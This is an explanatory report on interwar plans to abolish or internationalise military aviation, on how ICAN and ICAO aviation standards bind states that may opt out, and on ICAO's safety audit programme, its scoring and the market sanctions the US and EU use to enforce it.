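Britain wanted its own exception. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald's general plan of March 1933 would have abolished bombing except for police purposes in outlying regions. The Royal Air Force was already bombing rebellious communities in places such as Iraq. The Gisborne Times' *War from Air* (1933) reports that the exception "produced a storm" in May. Delegates asked sarcastically why remote regions should enjoy these fruits of civilisation when people nearer the capital could not. The American delegate insisted on a ban without exceptions.

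Anthony Eden, for Britain, replied that bombing caused fewer casualties than using large numbers of troops, and that a warning was usually enough. He offered to name the regions concerned. This did not resolve the military difficulty, because Britain's neighbours would still have to trust it not to use the bombers and trained crews it kept for Iraq in Europe.

The Air Ministry in London had a stake in the exception. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, a recent history of British pressure groups, finds that policing the empire was the ministry's main argument against abolishing bombing. The Air League, a lobby for British air power, made the same case to newspapers and members of parliament in late 1932. The history makes only cautious claims about the League's influence. The disarmament campaigner Philip Noel Baker thought the air lobby was a main reason air disarmament was defeated,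 but he had lost the argument and had reason to blame powerful opponents.

Historians also disagree about how much harm the exception did. Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, quotes Dick Richardson's judgement that it made Britain "the laughing stock of Geneva". Major-General Temperley, who was at Geneva with the British delegation, also criticised the exception but did not think it had wrecked the conference.

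### Germany's demand for equality

Germany wanted the other powers to recognise its equal rights, which meant ending a system in which Versailles disarmed Germany alone. France at first wanted to keep the Versailles limits permanently. The German delegation walked out in July 1932 and returned only after Britain, France and the United States accepted, in December, the goal of "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". Adolf Hitler was chancellor by the time the conference met again.

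MacDonald's plan would have replaced the disarmament clauses of Versailles and given Germany equality in land forces within five years. France accepted it on condition that supervision be tried for four years before any reductions took place. The condition was reasonable given Germany's record of evasion, but the German government saw it as probation. Germany left the conference on 14 October 1933. Hitler later offered to accept supervision if Germany could have, among other things, an air force half the size of France's. France ended the negotiations in April 1934, and the conference adjourned for good in June.

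### Was the French plan sincere?

Temperley believed that the plan's designers "did not mean to disarm at all". Davies found evidence for this view in the French foreign ministry's archives. Louis Aubert, one of the designers, privately admitted in January 1932 that the idea of common action against aggressors was "unreal". He wrote that the proposal was real only as a tactic, because the conference was a kind of theatre in which governments had to win over public opinion.

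The French historian Maurice Vaïsse defends France's general caution. Germany had invaded France twice since 1870. Britain and the United States had guaranteed France help in 1919, but the guarantee lapsed when the American Senate refused to ratify it. Davies goes further, arguing that France made greater concessions than any other power.

His evidence mostly comes from after June 1932, when a new government took office. In November the war minister, Joseph Paul-Boncour, proposed that continental states should keep only militias and place their heavier weapons under international control. General Weygand, the head of the army, bitterly opposed him. By September 1933 France was ready to destroy its heavy weapons after the trial period, without any new British or American guarantee.

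Each interpretation may be right about a different government. Aubert's note is evidence that Pierre Laval's right-wing government, in which Tardieu was war minister, did not expect the February plan to succeed. But it is one adviser's note, and it concerns common action rather than airliners. Paul-Boncour's willingness to fight his own generals suggests that the later offers were genuine, but those offers centred on armies and supervision rather than the air unions. The British ignored the Tardieu Plan, so France never had to show whether it would hand over its bombers.

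### An international air force

Zaidi stresses that many supporters of international control hoped to use the bomber to enforce peace rather than ban it. In *World police for world peace*, Holman (2010) attributes the idea's popularity in Britain to a combination of two beliefs. Liberals had long thought that international law could prevent war, and after 1918 many people also came to believe in the "knock-out blow", a surprise air attack on cities that would force a country to surrender within days or weeks.

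In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through", which became the best-known expression of the fear of air attack. In the same speech he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and controlling civil aviation internationally.

Early proposals relied on national air forces. In 1922 Lord Robert Cecil, who had helped create the League of Nations, suggested that its members earmark aircraft to crush anyone who launched a sudden air attack. By 1927 the psychologist William McDougall was proposing a separate international force that would be the only air force in the world, so that no nation would think of resisting it.

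Noel Baker published perhaps the most influential plan in 1934. He wanted a single corps that the League would recruit, pay and command. He estimated that a thousand aircraft would be enough for Europe at first and would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European governments were spending on their own air forces. The chief of staff would come from a smaller country, such as Sweden or the Netherlands, because the great powers would not trust an officer from a rival. The bases would also be in smaller countries, so that no powerful government could seize the League's aircraft.

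He gave the force fighters but no bombers. He reasoned that once states had disbanded their air forces, it would face only converted civil aircraft, which specialised fighters could easily outperform. It could also destroy the airfields an aggressor was using. But as a last resort, he would have let the League mobilise the world's airliners to bomb the aggressor's cities. The journalist Jonathan Griffin was more concerned with who owned civil aircraft. He described a world airline that would own every aircraft and airfield, with no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country.

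Supporters of an international air force could not agree on what it was for. Some wanted it only to intercept raids. Others, such as the former air force officer L.E.O. Charlton, wanted it to punish aggressors. Charlton imagined it bombing Italian ports and dams until the Italian government gave up a war against Egypt.

The idea had support in all the main British parties. In 1934 the League of Nations Union, the country's leading internationalist organisation, adopted a version of it, and in 1935 the Labour Party put it in its election manifesto. Winston Churchill became president of the British section of the New Commonwealth, a society that promoted an international police force. The society had only 1,772 members by 1936.

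Critics raised different objections to these plans. J.M. Spaight, an Air Ministry lawyer, believed that no nation would let the League decide between war and peace, and that Europe would have to become a federation before it could have a common air force. The pacifist Helena Swanwick warned that a government expecting the League to rule against it might attack first. The communist Tom Wintringham asked why anyone should assume that an international police force would be benevolent.

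Germany and Italy made the plans more expensive and less likely to be adopted. By 1937 neither country would have joined, so Charlton calculated that the international force needed to be a third stronger than the largest national air force, or about 3,000 aircraft. After the Munich agreement of 1938, he concluded that there was no time left to create it and called for faster British rearmament.

### The United Nations Charter

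Interest in international control of air power revived as an Allied victory approached. Spaight now hoped that the wartime alliance would become the basis of a new international society, which would use bombers against aggression. The Australian and New Zealand plan for international airlines at the 1944 Chicago conference was part of the same revival.

Article 45 of the UN Charter asks members to keep national air force contingents "immediately available" for joint enforcement action. This was much less than Noel Baker had wanted. The aircraft and crews would still belong to national air forces, and each member would agree with the Security Council on the size of its contribution. The Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives, would help the Council plan the use of these forces. Any permanent member could veto an operation.

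In April 1947 the UN's Military Staff Committee reported that it had agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles of general principle. The Soviet Union wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to provide equal forces of each kind. The United States and others wanted contributions of comparable value that could differ in type, so one country might send mostly aircraft and another mostly troops. The committee also disagreed about where to station the forces and how soon they should withdraw after an operation. The Soviet government had reason to worry about a UN force in which most of the bombers were American and based near its borders. No UN member has ever concluded an agreement to supply forces under Article 43 of the Charter.

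Internationalists had meanwhile turned their attention to atomic energy, which they also proposed to put under international control.

### Why the plans failed

Air power was much harder to control than warships or heavy guns because a state could build up an airline and convert its aircraft for attack. This problem grew as disarmament went further. A few dozen armed airliners were a minor danger to a strong air force, but if every country gave up its fighters and bombers, the country with the most airliners would have the strongest air fleet. A serious plan therefore had to cover civil aviation, which brought in airlines, manufacturers and colonial governments that had nothing to gain from disarmament. The French memorandum proposed a solution that was workable on paper, so conversion alone does not explain the failure at Geneva.

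Fear of a first strike gave the plans their public support, but it also made governments reluctant to give up bombers before everyone else did. An enemy could bomb a capital before the League had met. The League's founding treaty also left each member free to decide whether to join in military action, which is why the French plan let a victim strike back without waiting for permission. The Second World War showed that bombing took much longer to decide a war than people had feared, but no minister could safely have counted on that in 1932.

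Unequal status gave some states a reason to reject even well-designed rules. Germany would not accept permanent inferiority. France would not accept equality with a country that had twice as good an opportunity to rearm secretly as openly. Britain wanted other states to renounce bombing but claimed the right to bomb in its own empire. A compromise on numbers could not easily satisfy all three, because raising Germany's status would reduce France's security.

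Verification was a weak point even in Germany, where inspectors had significant powers. They could enter factories, and they counted 190 illegal aircraft, but they could not stop German firms from moving abroad or recover the aircraft that had already left. The Allies obtained Germany's agreement by threatening to occupy the Ruhr, and no one could have coerced Britain, France or the United States in that way. At Geneva the experts put off the question of supervision, and Germany left when France insisted on a trial.

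Governments would not trust any authority with a decisive force, and this seems to have been the most basic obstacle. Even a perfect inspection system would not have settled who would act on a violation, or how quickly. George Orwell wrote in 1941, about plans for world control of the air, that none of the five great military powers "would think of submitting to such a thing".

The negotiations of 1945 to 1947 support this view. Germany was occupied and disarmed, so its demand for equality was no longer an obstacle, and Article 45 of the UN Charter did not require any country to give up its airliners. The five powers had just won a war together, but they still could not agree on who should supply the aircraft or where to base them. However, the growing hostility between the Soviet Union and the United States might have prevented almost any joint force.

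## How do international aviation standards bind states that can opt out?

Governments refused to let an international body own bombers, but they let ICAN write binding rules for flying. ICAN could change its rules on matters such as lights, log books and pilots' licences by a vote, and the changes bound even members that had voted against them. Its successor, ICAO, has less legal power, because a member may depart from almost any ICAO standard if it informs the organisation. But nearly every state belongs to ICAO, while the United States, Germany, China and the Soviet Union all stayed outside ICAN.

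### ICAN's binding annexes

The Paris Convention of 1919 had eight annexes. Seven were technical and covered registration marks, airworthiness certificates, log books, lights and air traffic rules, licences, maps and weather reports. Under Article 34, the International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN) could amend these seven with three quarters of all possible votes. An amendment took effect as soon as ICAN had notified the members, and no parliament had to ratify it. ICAN could not amend the eighth annex, on customs, this way because governments regarded customs as a national matter.

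*The Regulatory Function of ICAN and ICAO* (Erler, 1964) traces the procedure to the peace conference. The French draft had no permanent commission, and the British draft allowed a commission to change technical rules only by unanimous vote. General Patrick, an American delegate, proposed majority voting instead, and the conference agreed.

The five main Allied powers could accept majority voting because together they held more than half the votes under the original formula. In Erler's view, they would not have accepted a system in which countries with little aviation could outvote them. A 1923 protocol replaced this formula with a rule that any majority must include at least three of the five. A 1929 protocol gave every member an equal vote, which Erler takes as a sign that the large powers had come to trust ICAN's work.

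ICAN began amending annexes at its first two sessions, in July and October 1922, and the UK government's *Convention for the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1923) includes the resulting changes to four of them. But the three-quarters rule counted absences as votes against a change, and small countries often sent nobody. At six of the first 23 sessions, ICAN could amend an annex only if every state present agreed. At three others, a single large power could block a change. The 1929 protocol eased this by requiring three quarters of the votes of the states present, as long as those votes made up two thirds of all possible votes.

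ICAN also softened its own rules. The annex on air traffic let a state make special rules for its own territory in exceptional circumstances, if it published them and informed ICAN. The annex on licences let a state license pilots for domestic flying on easier terms, but these licences were not valid over other members' territory. The treaty change needed for common rules on radio equipment never came into force, so ICAN sent the rules to governments as recommendations, and governments put them into national law.

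Some countries outside ICAN also followed its rules. Erler cites an American lawyer who found that US civil air regulations of the late 1930s closely followed the pattern of the Paris annexes. Legal obligation was therefore not the only reason for uniformity, even when ICAN's rules were binding.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether the binding rules kept the United States out of ICAN. Shawcross and Beaumont argued in their textbook on air law that the rules created a constitutional difficulty, because changes to a treaty of this kind need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Erler replies that the American delegation itself proposed majority voting, and that the government's formal reservations concerned customs and the League of Nations. He blames isolationist politicians. His argument about the constitution is persuasive, but he also quotes a 1929 American statement that the government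 "could not well agree" to give ICAN wider authority to make binding rules. Dislike of international legislation probably also played a part.

### The change at Chicago

Canada's draft for the 1944 conference would have kept most of the ICAN system, and amendments would have bound every member once two thirds of the assembly voted for them. The American draft let a majority of states reject a new regulation before it took effect. Canada, the United States and Britain then agreed on a joint draft in which a small board would adopt amendments by a two-thirds vote, and these would take effect unless a majority of members disapproved.

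The delegates on the technical committee doubted that one rule about legal force would suit every subject, because they thought safety required worldwide uniformity in some matters, while in others uniformity was only convenient or cheaper. They also ran out of time to finish twelve annexes in a form that every government could accept. They hoped at most for a set of recommendations that each state would promise to follow as far as its circumstances allowed. The final Convention made this promise the general rule and calls the standards "annexes" only "for convenience".

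| | ICAN | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts a rule | All members | The Council, now 36 elected states |
| Majority needed | At first three quarters of all possible votes; under the 1929 protocol, three quarters of the votes present and two thirds of all possible votes | Two thirds of the Council |
| Can members reject it together? | Only by voting it down | Yes, if a majority of all members disapproves |
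| Can one member depart from it? | Only where the annex allowed | Yes, if it notifies a difference, except from the rules of the air over the high seas |

### Standards and Recommended Practices

The Chicago Convention uses the terms "standard" and "recommended practice" without defining them, so ICAO's first Assembly defined them in 1947. A Standard is a specification whose uniform application ICAO recognises as necessary for the safety or regularity of international air navigation. Members "will conform" to it, and a member that cannot must notify the Council. A Recommended Practice is a specification whose uniform application is desirable for safety, regularity or efficiency. Members "will endeavour" to conform and have no duty to report if they don't, though the Council has invited them to do so where the information matters for safety.

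Standards use "shall", and Recommended Practices use "should". The two, known together as SARPs, also appear in different type.

ICAO also issues Procedures for Air Navigation Services, which contain operating details that change too often for an annex or are not yet mature enough for one. The Council approves them by a simple majority. Erler counted 15 annexes in 1964. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 SARPs in 19 annexes, along with six sets of procedures.

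### From proposal to national law

The rules of the air, which include the right-of-way rule for converging aircraft, were among the first Standards and took more than three years to adopt. The technical committee at Chicago wrote a draft in 1944, but the conference accepted it only as a model for further study. The ICAO Council adopted the rules as Annex 2 in April 1948 and first amended them in November 1951.

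According to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, a new Standard begins as an expert group's recommendation to the Air Navigation Commission, a body of specialists whom governments nominate and the Council appoints. The Commission reviews the draft, sends it to member states and industry for comment, and revises it. It then passes the text to the Council with an impact assessment and an implementation plan. ICAO says a proposal typically takes about two years to reach adoption.

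Article 90 of the Convention governs the last stage. Two thirds of the Council must vote for the new text at a meeting called for that purpose, which means 24 votes if all Council members are counted. ICAO then submits the text to all member states, which have at least three months to register disapproval. If a majority of them disapprove, the text does not take effect.

According to *ICAO Amendment Process*, an undated guide, the Council normally adopts an amendment in March. States have until four months after the Council's session ends to disapprove it, and the amendment applies from November. On this calendar, a proposal made in March 2025 would typically come to a vote in March 2027 and apply from November 2027, 32 months after it was made.

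Stopping a Standard would take objections from 97 of the 193 member states, and according to the guide this has never happened. States have already commented on the draft by the time they can object, and a government that still dislikes the result can file a difference for itself, so it has little reason to organise a majority against the text.

An adopted Standard has to enter national law before it changes what a pilot or an airline must do at home, so how soon it takes effect there depends partly on how quickly each country changes its regulations. ICAN's members had faced the same task. Italy's air code of 1923 gave ICAN's rules force in Italy automatically, but most governments issued their own orders to carry the rules out.

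### Filing a difference

Under Article 38, a state must notify ICAO immediately if it finds a Standard impracticable, cannot bring its own rules fully into line, or considers a different rule necessary. If a Standard is amended and a state does not change its own regulations to match, it must give notice within sixty days of the amendment's adoption. The Council must then immediately tell all other members.

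The Convention does not define "impracticable", and governments have read the word generously. In 1949 the United States listed five situations that would justify a departure:

- the Standard would harm the national interest;
- the government would need new legislation;
- it did not have the money;
- the change would cause substantial hardship to American aviation;
- existing American practice was safer.

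Erler worried that uniformity would suffer if every member used such criteria. The fifth reason is less troubling than the others, since a country that demands more than the Standard does not expose foreign passengers to extra danger. But a stricter rule may confuse a foreign pilot who expects the common one, so it also needs a notice.

Lawyers disagree about the legal force of Standards that states can opt out of. Some have called ICAO a true international legislature whose Standards are binding. Erler calls the Standards recommendations, because a majority of states can block them and any state can depart from them at any time, even after years of compliance. But he thinks members have a legal duty to cooperate in good faith and apply the Standards where they can, and that a state breaks the Convention if it departs without giving notice.

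The Convention gives ICAO modest means of responding to infractions. The Council must report any infraction to the other members, and must also report it to the Assembly if the state does not act within a reasonable time. If a dispute reaches a formal decision and a state refuses to comply, the Assembly may suspend that state's vote.

### No opt-out over the high seas

Article 12 of the Chicago Convention is the main exception to states' freedom to opt out. A state has some latitude over its own territory, but over the high seas "the rules in force shall be those established under this ...". When the Council adopted Annex 2, it stated that the annex applies there "without exception".

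ICAO thus has the kind of power over the oceans that ICAN had over most technical matters. Two thirds of the Council can adopt a rule of flight there that binds every member, including those that objected, unless a majority of all members rejects it. Erler considers this genuine international legislation. A state may apply extra rules to its own aircraft over the oceans only if they do not conflict with Annex 2 or with other countries' freedom to fly.

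The exception exists because two airliners from different countries could otherwise meet over the Atlantic under different rules, and neither pilot would know whose applied. Over land, one government is responsible for the rules, so a pilot can look them up. Governments can accept a common rule over the ocean without giving up control of their own territory.

The exception is also narrow. It covers only the flight and manoeuvre of aircraft, so a state can still file a difference about the training of a crew that crosses the ocean. It does not cover air forces, because the Convention excludes state aircraft.

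No international police force enforces the rules of the air. Under Article 12, the country where an aircraft is registered must ensure that it obeys the rules wherever it flies, and must prosecute anyone who breaks them. In October 2026 ICAO reported that countries' enforcement was "inconsistent" and that "coordination is often lacking", according to CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*.

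ICAO's Legal Committee proposed the first guidance document on this article and a platform that would let one country report a suspected violation to the right official in another. It also said that countries could respond to violations with fines, civil actions or retraining as well as criminal prosecution. The criticism shows that removing the right to opt out of a rule does not guarantee that governments will enforce it, though it does not show how often pilots break the rules at sea, because it also covers flights over land.

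### Recognition of certificates and licences

Article 33 gives states a reason to meet the Standards even where they may depart from them, because other members must recognise a state's certificates and licences only if its requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum. For flights over its own territory, a state may also refuse to recognise a licence that a foreign government has issued to one of the state's own citizens. This lets it stop a pilot who failed at home from qualifying abroad and coming back to fly.

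A government that licenses airline pilots with less training than a Standard requires can meet its duty under Article 38 by notifying ICAO of the difference. Article 39 then requires each pilot's licence to list the points on which the pilot falls short, and Article 40 bars the pilot from flying internationally without the permission of each country entered. The notice makes the lower requirement lawful at home, but other governments do not have to accept it. Pilots whose governments require more training than the Standard face no such restriction.

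The same rules apply to aircraft that fall short of an airworthiness Standard, and other countries may also refuse to register them.

The Convention phases in new Standards. A new airworthiness Standard applies only to aircraft types whose prototypes are submitted for certification at least three years after its adoption. A new licensing Standard at first applies only to people who obtain their licences at least a year after its adoption, but after five years it applies to everyone whose licence is still valid. An airline therefore doesn't have to ground its fleet or dismiss its crews whenever ICAO raises a minimum standard.

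### Why most states comply anyway

Foreign governments can turn away crews that fall below the international minimum, so a country that files many differences from the licensing standards puts its own airlines at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is greatest for countries whose airlines fly to many foreign destinations, and these countries' rules also affect the most international passengers.

Manufacturers add to the pressure to comply. If an airliner's design fell short of a Standard, a company selling it in fifty countries would have to ask each one for special treatment. Building to the Standard is usually simpler, and a small country that buys the aircraft then gets a compliant design without writing its own detailed code. Insurers have a similar interest because they would have to pay after an accident, though their influence is harder to trace than a government's refusal.

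The strongest pressure on states to meet ICAO's standards comes from large markets. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on what other institutions can teach AI regulators, Julia Morse writes that ICAO has relied on individual governments and the private sector to enforce its standards. The United States and the European Union check other countries against those standards and may restrict flights from countries with poor results. Losing access to either market can be very expensive for an airline. Morse also notes that this arrangement works only if the enforcing governments have clear reasons to punish those who fall short.

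The right to opt out also makes it easier for states to join. Erler reports that Brazil wanted very much to join ICAN but held back because vast regions of the country had no adequate communications, rescue or police services. Under the Chicago Convention, such a country can join, meet the Standards it can and declare which ones it does not meet. The Council can also adopt a demanding Standard without waiting for the poorest member to be ready, whereas ICAN had to put exceptions into the annexes or issue a recommendation.

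However, the pressure to comply is probably weaker for airports and ground services than for pilots and aircraft. A foreign government can refuse to recognise a pilot's licence or an aircraft's certificate, but if another country's runway markings or weather reports fall short, it can only warn its airlines or tell them to stay away, which also hurts its own passengers. Article 28 also requires states to provide airports, radio and weather services only "so far as" they find it practicable.

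### Did notification create a habit of compliance?

Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), which proposes a world organisation for AI, argues that ICAO achieved near-universal adoption of its standards through Article 38's duty to notify rather than through sanctions. In this account, the duty produced a culture of compliance because other states could see who had departed from the rules.

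The post offers no figures, and the notices could not supply them. A country with no recorded differences may follow every Standard, or it may never have checked. A government that compares its rules with the annexes line by line may report dozens of differences. The ICAO Council treated silence as evidence of compliance in its early years, but by 1950 it had decided that this was "unsound". Other states see only the differences that a government has found and chosen to report, and a weak aviation authority is the least likely to find them. Since 1999 ICAO has also sent auditors to see how states supervise safety.

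The Chicago Convention has no fines, but under Articles 33 and 40 governments can keep substandard foreign aircraft or crews out of their airspace, which is a severe penalty for an airline. States must give notice when their rules differ from the international standards, and this helps other governments use that power by informing them of shortcomings they might not otherwise know about. It also warns pilots that a local rule differs from the one they learned. Notification probably contributes to compliance mainly in these ways.

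Recent complaints are consistent with this explanation. CAPA reported that IATA, the airlines' trade association, called in October 2026 for states to comply better with the standards on reporting accidents and sharing information about the risks of flying near conflict zones. Complying with these standards may embarrass a government, and they involve no certificate that another country could refuse. Morse thinks reputation can be powerful when states have similar priorities but may fail when their interests differ. ICAO's director of legal affairs said in September 2026 that geopolitical tensions, including disputes over overflights and airspace closures, increasingly distracted its governing bodies and made it harder to develop and implement common standards.

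## What do safety audits check, and do they make flying safer?

For its first half-century, ICAO relied on governments to report how well they applied its standards. Since 1999 it has also sent auditors to check. The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) covers nearly every member state and gives each one a percentage score. The auditors examine national aviation authorities, not airlines. These authorities license pilots, certify airlines and airports, and are supposed to keep checking them afterwards, which aviation officials call safety oversight.

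### Fifty years without audits

The Chicago Convention does not give ICAO a general right to inspect its members. Foreign officials could read a state's requirements for certificates and licences, but they could not easily tell whether the state enforced them. A government could copy ICAO's annexes into national law, hire no inspectors and report no differences between its rules and the standards.

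On 25 January 1990 a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. American investigators mainly blamed the crew, who had not declared a fuel emergency, and also criticised American air traffic management. The crash was therefore weak evidence about Colombia's aviation authority, but it drew attention to the United States' practice of admitting foreign airlines without checking the authorities that supervised them.

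In August 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to do so, later known as International Aviation Safety Assessment. The FAA's policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) gives the programme's history. The first assessments found that two thirds of the authorities fell short of their duties under the Chicago Convention, and the FAA began publishing its ratings in September 1994.

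ICAO began its own assessments in 1996, but only for states that volunteered. Donoghue (2010) writes in *A New Approach* that states agreed to the audits in 1997, but the ICAO paper *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* says that the heads of national aviation authorities recommended them at a conference that year. ICAO dates the Assembly resolution that made them mandatory to 1998. The programme started on 1 January 1999.

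"Mandatory" meant that every state had to sign the same memorandum with ICAO and could not change its terms. ICAO planned to audit all states within three years and then return to check whether they had corrected any problems.

The first audits covered only the annexes on licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO extended them to all the safety-related annexes and began a six-year cycle of about 40 audits a year. Donoghue reports that the cycle was costly and treated all nations equally, so a country with an excellent record took up as much of the auditors' time as one in serious difficulty.

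ICAO did not publish audit results at first. In 2006 the heads of national authorities agreed that the results should appear on ICAO's public website within two years. In 2010 the Assembly decided to replace the fixed audit cycle with continuous monitoring, partly, according to ICAO, so that other states and the travelling public would always have information about each country. The new system became fully operational in January 2013. States now report their own progress through an online system, and ICAO chooses where to send auditors based on past results, the amount of air traffic and progress on known problems.

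### What the auditors ask

ICAO divides oversight into eight "critical elements". Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, gives the average score for each element across the 159 states with results under continuous monitoring.

| Critical element | What a state needs | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
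| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's annexes | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | An authority with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Technical personnel | Qualification requirements and training for inspectors | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before anyone receives a licence or certificate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
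| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections of those who already hold one | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction of problems, by enforcement if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The first five elements concern what a state sets up, and the last three concern what its officials do with it. Over ten years, scores for the first five rose by an average of 9.6 points and scores for the last three by 3.7, probably because passing a law or writing a training plan is easier than grounding a politically well-connected airline.

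The auditors work from a standard list of protocol questions, which had 790 questions in the edition ICAO used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one critical element and one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness, accident investigation or airports. If the state cannot show enough evidence that it complies, the auditors issue a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". They leave out questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft manufacture in a country that builds no aircraft.

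According to the answers, about 45 per cent of states had not completed a programme for checking that their airlines still met the requirements. Around 40 per cent had no procedure for imposing fines, restrictions or suspensions on airlines that left known problems uncorrected. About 45 per cent did not ensure that their authorities could recruit and keep enough qualified staff, who can often earn more in the industry they would inspect.

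Over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system for finding and reporting differences from ICAO's standards. The other states' reports are probably incomplete.

### Effective implementation, with numbers

A state's score, called its effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. If 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country, and it answers 483 of the remaining 700 satisfactorily, it scores 69 per cent, about the world average. If it then corrects 42 failings, it has 525 satisfactory answers and reaches 75 per cent, ICAO's recent target for every state.

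The formula counts every question equally, so the total can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 450 of the 700 questions concern laws, staff and manuals, and 250 concern certification, surveillance and the correction of problems. The country could reach its 525 satisfactory answers with 425 from the first group and only 100 from the second. It would score 75 per cent overall but 40 per cent on what its inspectors do. ICAO therefore also calculates separate scores for the last three elements and for priority questions that relate most directly to flight safety.

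The score can fall without any decline in safety. If the country starts to build aircraft, 50 more questions might apply, and if it answers half of them satisfactorily, its score drops from 75 to 73.3 per cent. ICAO also recalculates scores whenever it revises the questions, so a change from one year to the next may partly reflect the revision.

### Corrective plans and urgent concerns

After an audit, the state sends ICAO a corrective action plan for the failings. ICAO's *EUR 2025 Annual Safety Report* (2025), on the European region, lists six requirements for these plans: they should be relevant to the finding, complete, detailed, specific about who will do what and when, realistic, and consistent with the state's other plans. ICAO closes a finding only after checking evidence that the state has corrected every part of the failing.

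States in the European region had submitted 82.68 per cent of the required plans but reported only 27.64 per cent as completed. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, reports that the programme identified 2,862 findings worldwide in 2025 and closed 985. These two figures cover different findings, but the backlog grew that year.

ICAO can check a state's corrections by sending experts to the country or, for matters such as legislation, by examining documents at its headquarters. Nigeria's score rose from 70.23 to 91.45 per cent after such a visit in 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). These visits focus on failings that a state believes it has corrected, so they are more likely than a new full audit to raise its score.

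Some failings are too dangerous to wait for an ordinary plan. ICAO issues a "significant safety concern" when a state lets someone who does not meet the minimum requirements use a licence or approval, creating an immediate risk to international flights. For example, an airline might be flying on a certificate it should never have received. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* records one new significant safety concern that year. A state can score low without one, because a failing such as a missing manual may not put any flight in immediate danger.

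### Scores and accidents in 2025

In July 2026 ICAO gave the world average for 2025 as 69 per cent, slightly below the 70.55 per cent it had given in September 2025 in a paper for its Africa-Indian Ocean region. That region's average had risen from 57.79 per cent in 2023 to 61.54 per cent, and a quarter of its states had reached 75 per cent. The European region, which has 55 states and includes Algeria and Russia, averaged 77.52 per cent, slightly less than in 2024. Worldwide, 86 states had reached 75 per cent by the end of 2024, according to ICAO (2025).

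Regional differences are largest in the correction of problems. The regional averages in ICAO's report on 2022 to 2024 were:

| Region | Legislation, 2024 (%) | Surveillance, 2024 (%) | Resolution of safety issues, 2024 (%) | Resolution of safety issues, 2014 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5 | 76.8 | 70.5 | 69.3 |
| South America | 78.3 | 62.1 | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| Middle East | 83.7 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 53.9 |
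| Asia and Pacific | 69.0 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| North and Central America and Caribbean | 74.5 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 64.0 |
| Eastern and southern Africa | 73.5 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Western and central Africa | 82.6 | 48.5 | 35.7 | 28.5 |

Western and central Africa scored nearly as high as Europe on legislation but only about half as high on resolving safety issues. Regional averages also hide large differences between neighbours. *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026), a presentation from the African airlines' association AFRAA, gives Africa an average of 62.2 per cent and Côte d'Ivoire 93.78 per cent. Three African states had significant safety concerns.

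ICAO's accident figures cover scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes weighing more than 5,700 kilograms. ICAO (2025) published those for 2023 and 2024, and the July 2026 release added 2025:

| Year | Accidents | Accidents per million departures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 66 | 1.87 | 72 |
| 2024 | 95 | 2.56 | 296 |
| 2025 | 85 | 2.2 | 387 |

Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but one of the four killed 260 people, so total deaths rose. IATA (2026) counted only 51 accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, although its total of 38.7 million flights was close to ICAO's 38 million. The two organisations evidently count different events as accidents, so their accident rates are not comparable.

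### Who can punish a weak regulator

ICAO can publish a poor score but cannot stop an airline from flying. The United States and the European Union can close their markets to an airline, and they do so in different ways.

The FAA puts each country it rates in one of two categories. Category 1 means that the country's aviation authority meets ICAO's standards. Its airlines may apply to fly to the United States, and American airlines may sell seats on their flights under American flight numbers (code-sharing). Category 2 means that the authority does not meet the standards. According to FAA (2019), either the country lacks the necessary laws or its authority is weak in areas such as expertise, trained staff or record-keeping.

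Costa Rica, which had held a Category 1 rating since 1996, fell to Category 2 in May 2019. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing services to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico fell to Category 2 in 2021. In April 2025, both countries were back in Category 1, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), while Bangladesh and the joint authority of six Eastern Caribbean states were in Category 2.

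The ratings apply only to flights to and from the United States and to code-sharing. A Category 2 country's airlines can still fly at home and to any other country that admits them. American airlines can also keep serving the country, so passengers may still be able to fly there while the local airline loses the chance to expand.

In 2022 the FAA began restricting countries before reaching a verdict on them. When it tells a country that it has concerns and plans a new assessment, it freezes that country's services and code-shares at their current level. The FAA considers USOAP results, among other factors, when choosing which countries to reassess, so an ICAO finding that carries no penalty in itself can lead to American restrictions.

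The European Union has published an air safety list since 2006. Airlines on the list may not fly to EU airports, or may do so only under conditions, such as using particular aircraft. The European Commission can list a single airline or all the airlines that a weak authority certifies. The list also names airlines that do not serve Europe, which warns European travellers who might use them elsewhere.

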